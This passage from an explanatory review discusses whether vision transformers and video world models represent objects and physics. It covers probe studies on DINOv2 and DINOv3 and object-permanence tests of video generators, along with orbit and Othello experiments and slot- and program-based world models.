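Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a model that predicts video piece by piece, had a related limitation. After 1.07 seconds, it showed evidence of remembering a ball in a stationary box in 97% of scenes. When the box moved with the ball inside, this fell to 53%, and to 23% after 2.13 seconds. A robot that moves a covered bowl of strawberries would need a model that handles this case.

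### Patches of the same object

The surprise tests don't show whether a network represents an object as one thing. Many image networks are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and calculate a list of numbers for each. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether these numbers reveal which patches belong to the same object. They left the networks unchanged and trained a small readout, usually called a probe, on pairs of patches. In its simplest form, the most successful type of readout calculates

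score = xᵀWy + b

where x and y are the lists for the two patches, W is a table of learned weights and b is a constant. A high score means "same object".

Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs come from different objects. The readout was right 90.2% of the time on DINOv2-Large, which learns to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture. It reached 82.9% on CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, but only 76.3% on MAE, which learns to fill in the pixels of hidden patches. MAE's training is the most like predicting a camera's frames, and its accuracy was the lowest. Together with VideoMAEv2's scores, this suggests that training a network to predict raw pixels is a poor way to get object representations that are easy to read out.

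In a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the individual cars. Later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together, so finding a particular car in this network requires looking in the right layer.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network's performance depends on the signal. They took the part of each patch's activity that the readout used and shuffled it among the patches of the same picture. A standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and the network's training error rose. This is better evidence than the readout alone, but the shuffling may also have damaged other information in that part of the activity, and Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the signal causes good performance.

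Later work found that the signal is less like a representation of a whole object than 90% accuracy suggests. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how it changes with the distance d between two patches of the same object. This formula fitted well:

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

The first term fades with distance, while the second, c, stays constant. For the newer DINOv3, on one set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches, so the first term shrank by about 63% every 5.5 patches. The readout's probability that two patches belonged together fell from 0.69 for close pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. On another set, the readout correctly linked 97.5% of pairs within objects of two to four patches but only 61.6% within objects of 64 patches or more.

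Part of the signal also reflects the class of object a patch shows. The readout was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. It might therefore separate a strawberry from its bowl but fail to separate two strawberries in the bowl. The readout did no worse on partly hidden objects once Singal compared objects of the same size.

In some networks, information about objects is present but hard to use. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) tested a common way to find objects without labels, which groups image patches with similar features. DINOv2 and DINOv3 did much worse than the original DINO because a group of dimensions that doesn't help find objects dominated the comparison between patches. Scaling down these dimensions raised the overlap between a small DINOv2 network's outlines and the correct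 ones from 24% to 70% on one set of videos. The network hadn't changed, so its earlier failure came largely from how the method compared its features.

### What a readout can show

A successful readout shows that the network contains information in a form the readout can extract, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough readout could even find a strawberry in the raw pixels, because they already contain any information the network has about the present scene. Researchers therefore usually keep readouts simple and compare them with controls.

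V-JEPA 2 illustrates the difference between holding information and using it. Its encoder kept information about a boxed ball, but its predictor barely used that information. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that readouts may be able to extract several different descriptions of the world from the same activity, and that a successful readout can't show which of them the network uses.

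Some researchers have reported that video generators contain more information about physics than appears in their output, because readouts do better on their internal activity than on the output. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, tested this with models that generate movements from text. These models start from noise and remove it in steps, estimating the finished movement at each step. At first, the internal activity seemed to reveal more about balance and flight than the estimate did. But when Ghorbani tuned all the readouts equally well, adding the internal activity improved the result by at most 0.01, which suggests that the earlier difference mostly reflected how easy the information was to extract.

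A failed readout is also inconclusive. Ghorbani found that linear readouts of the video generator Wan 2.1 missed information about whether a clip was plausible, but this information became readable after one fixed nonlinear step.

Interfering with the network gives stronger evidence. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) combined readouts and interventions in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. It is the closest test of Q Home's reuse idea inside networks trained only to predict. The study trained readouts at every layer to tell possible IntPhys clips from impossible ones and to identify the direction of a moving ball. Both readouts began to work about a third of the way through the network. At that depth in V-JEPA 2, accuracy on the IntPhys clips rose sharply from about 50% to between 85% and 95%.

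Only 7% to 13% of the network activity that the IntPhys readout used overlapped with the activity that encoded direction, which is no more than chance would produce. The two readouts might overlap more if the network reused its representation of direction to judge whether a clip was possible.

The two tasks did share some processing. Transformers pass information between patches through components called attention heads. Joseph and colleagues blocked the heads at this depth from using patches close together in time. Accuracy on the IntPhys clips fell from 78% to 52%, and the readout of direction also got worse. Accuracy at classifying still photographs fell only from 34% to 30%.

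They conclude that the network builds separate representations for separate tasks and has no compact set of reusable physical variables. This counts against reuse but doesn't rule it out, because a network could calculate one quantity from another and store the result elsewhere.

The experiment also shows how hard it can be to edit a variable after finding it. Changing the activity along one dimension left the ball's decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target. The researchers had to change dozens of dimensions together to bring the error below half a degree. An engineer would not find a single number for direction in this network, or be able to set a robot's goal by changing one.

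### Scenes that wait for the camera

Video generators have a more obvious problem with hidden objects. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 of them on 9,600 videos. In one example, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, so it should be on the bed when the camera turns back. The generators often showed objects in the same state as when the camera turned away.

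Only 2,073 of the videos hid the object and then showed it again clearly enough to judge. Systems that took only written camera instructions usually kept the object in view, so most of their videos could not be used for the test. Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the scene, brought the object back in 73% of its videos, but its score for the object's final state was only 0.64 out of 1.

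Gen3C scored 0.71 when the object should have moved elsewhere and 0.56 when it should have changed in place, for example by being folded or tipped over. Its record of surface positions helps it redraw the room but doesn't include changes the camera never recorded. Larger models weren't reliably better. A version of Wan with 14 billion parameters scored 0.62, while one with 1.3 billion scored 0.66.

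Some designers have tried to fix this by tracking the state of the world separately from drawing it. *LiveWorld* (2026) has one process that updates things outside the camera's view and another that draws what the camera sees. LiveWorld scored only 0.60 for the final state in Lu and colleagues' test, even though this looks like the right structure for permanence. The comparison is rough, because each model's score covers only the videos in which its object came back. Still, storing the state of the world separately doesn't guarantee that it will be correct.

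These scores come from a vision-language model, which the researchers checked against 2,547 human verdicts. *World Observer* (2026) argues that such a judge can't verify where an object moved while it was out of view. That is a serious problem for a crowded street, but less so for a cat whose jump onto a bed is described in the prompt.

*Persistent Computational State* (Lin, 2026) argues that models lose scenes partly because of the software that runs them. A program may call a model many times to explore different futures, and if the software discards the model's internal state between calls, the model loses the scene, however well it had represented it. This explanation applies better to a simulator that has to return to an earlier scene than to a single continuous clip.

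Sometimes the cause is a short memory. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026), which tests whether processes continue while hidden, reports that one model, AETHER, loses the object before the camera has finished turning because it can use only 41 frames.

Video models can also lose track of solid objects behind a screen. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, three coloured balls roll behind a barrier and should come out in the same lanes. In the video generated by Seedance 2.5, the balls came out in a way that didn't match their earlier paths. In another test, a cup hides a ball on a turntable. A model trained for such tasks moved the hidden ball around with the turntable and revealed it under the right cup. So video models can learn to track hidden objects, but ordinary training on large amounts of video doesn't reliably teach them to.

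### Orbits without gravity

In 2024, Kang and colleagues reported that video generators could fit the motion in their training data but fail on motion outside it. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in a setting where the correct physics is known exactly. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of the planets and their sun and learned to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

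The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and sun and r is the distance between them. The model predicted the forces poorly. The researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law for a learner that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

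Part of this test may have been unfair, because the identifiability problem arises here too. If a planet is much lighter than its sun, its mass has almost no effect on its path. A model that has learned only from paths then has little information about the mass, which it needs to calculate the force.

Experiments with Othello gave another reason for doubt. Othello-GPT uses its encoding of the board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether such networks also use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position a random label, trained the network on a few examples, and checked whether different sequences of moves that led to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. Othello training did help the other four types of network they tested.

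When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks had recovered as much of the board as they needed for the next prediction. A camera model might similarly represent enough of a strawberry to predict the next frame and miss anything that doesn't affect that prediction.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit model's failure to choices in its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so poorly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions a new transformer could use.

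With 100 past positions, readouts found the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the result reversed, and the fit for the force rose to about 0.999. A standard approximation shows why. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt is a short time step, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

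The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to compute the bend, which depends on the force, but a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

The network that fitted ellipses predicted better, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network that predicted best would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented force less exactly. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian model by restricting what the network could use, and they had to know which restriction suited the physics.

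Even their success depends on readouts. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. The network receives two of these and predicts the third, so a linear readout might compute much of the force from them even if the network never uses force in its own calculations. A better test would be to change the supposed force inside the network and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

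### Models built from separate parts

The reuse argument might work better for systems designed with separate parts. The most common of these are slot-based models, which apply the same learned rules to every slot. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) compared one such model, SlotContrast, with a method that finds objects in each frame independently. It scored each method on how well the objects it found matched labelled ones, with 0 for chance and 100 for a perfect match.

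| Test on real videos | Each frame separately | SlotContrast |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects within a frame | 41.7 | 41.9 |
| Keeping the same objects across a video | 12.1 | 32.1 |

Linking frames helped SlotContrast track objects but not find them. The paper argues that slots mostly pick out structure the image encoder has already learned. Even with this help, SlotContrast's score of 32 means that its slots often don't correspond to the same objects throughout a video.

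Day and colleagues' 3D network comes closer to learning its objects by prediction, though it too had built-in outputs for them. PLATO (2022) had more help because, according to Xie and Alanwar, it learned to respond to impossible events from input already organised by object. Its success therefore shows what a network can learn about objects once they have been picked out for it, but not how it would find them itself.

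Vafa and colleagues point to a similar counterpart to the orbit experiments, a 2023 graph neural network that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data. A graph neural network applies the same learned function to every pair of connected items. The learned function is a good example of a reusable part that matches something real, but the designers had given it its meaning by building Newton's laws of motion into the network.

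There is some evidence that a better internal state helps with new tasks. Among Vafa and colleagues' Othello networks, those whose answers depended more consistently on the board also did better at new tasks, such as judging which colour had more tiles. This is a correlation across a few types of network. It concerns whether a network uses the right state, not whether it built that state from small reusable patterns. To test reuse, researchers would need to compare two otherwise identical systems, one with shared parts and one without, on scenes neither had seen.

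World-models made of programs most closely resemble Q Home's proposal. PoE-World (2025) assembled its model from many small programs. More recent systems use programs to keep track of what a video generator would otherwise lose. In *WorldRuler* (2026), rules update the stored state of each object, such as whether a gate is open, and the system links that object to a region of the picture before the generator draws it. The gate can then stay open while it is out of view.

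The gate has its own entry in such a program, so anyone can find it and, if the entry is wrong, correct it without searching through millions of weights. But the rules already name the gate, so the network didn't have to discover it by predicting frames. A robot that relied on a program like this would still need a way to recognise a strawberry if nobody had written an entry for it.
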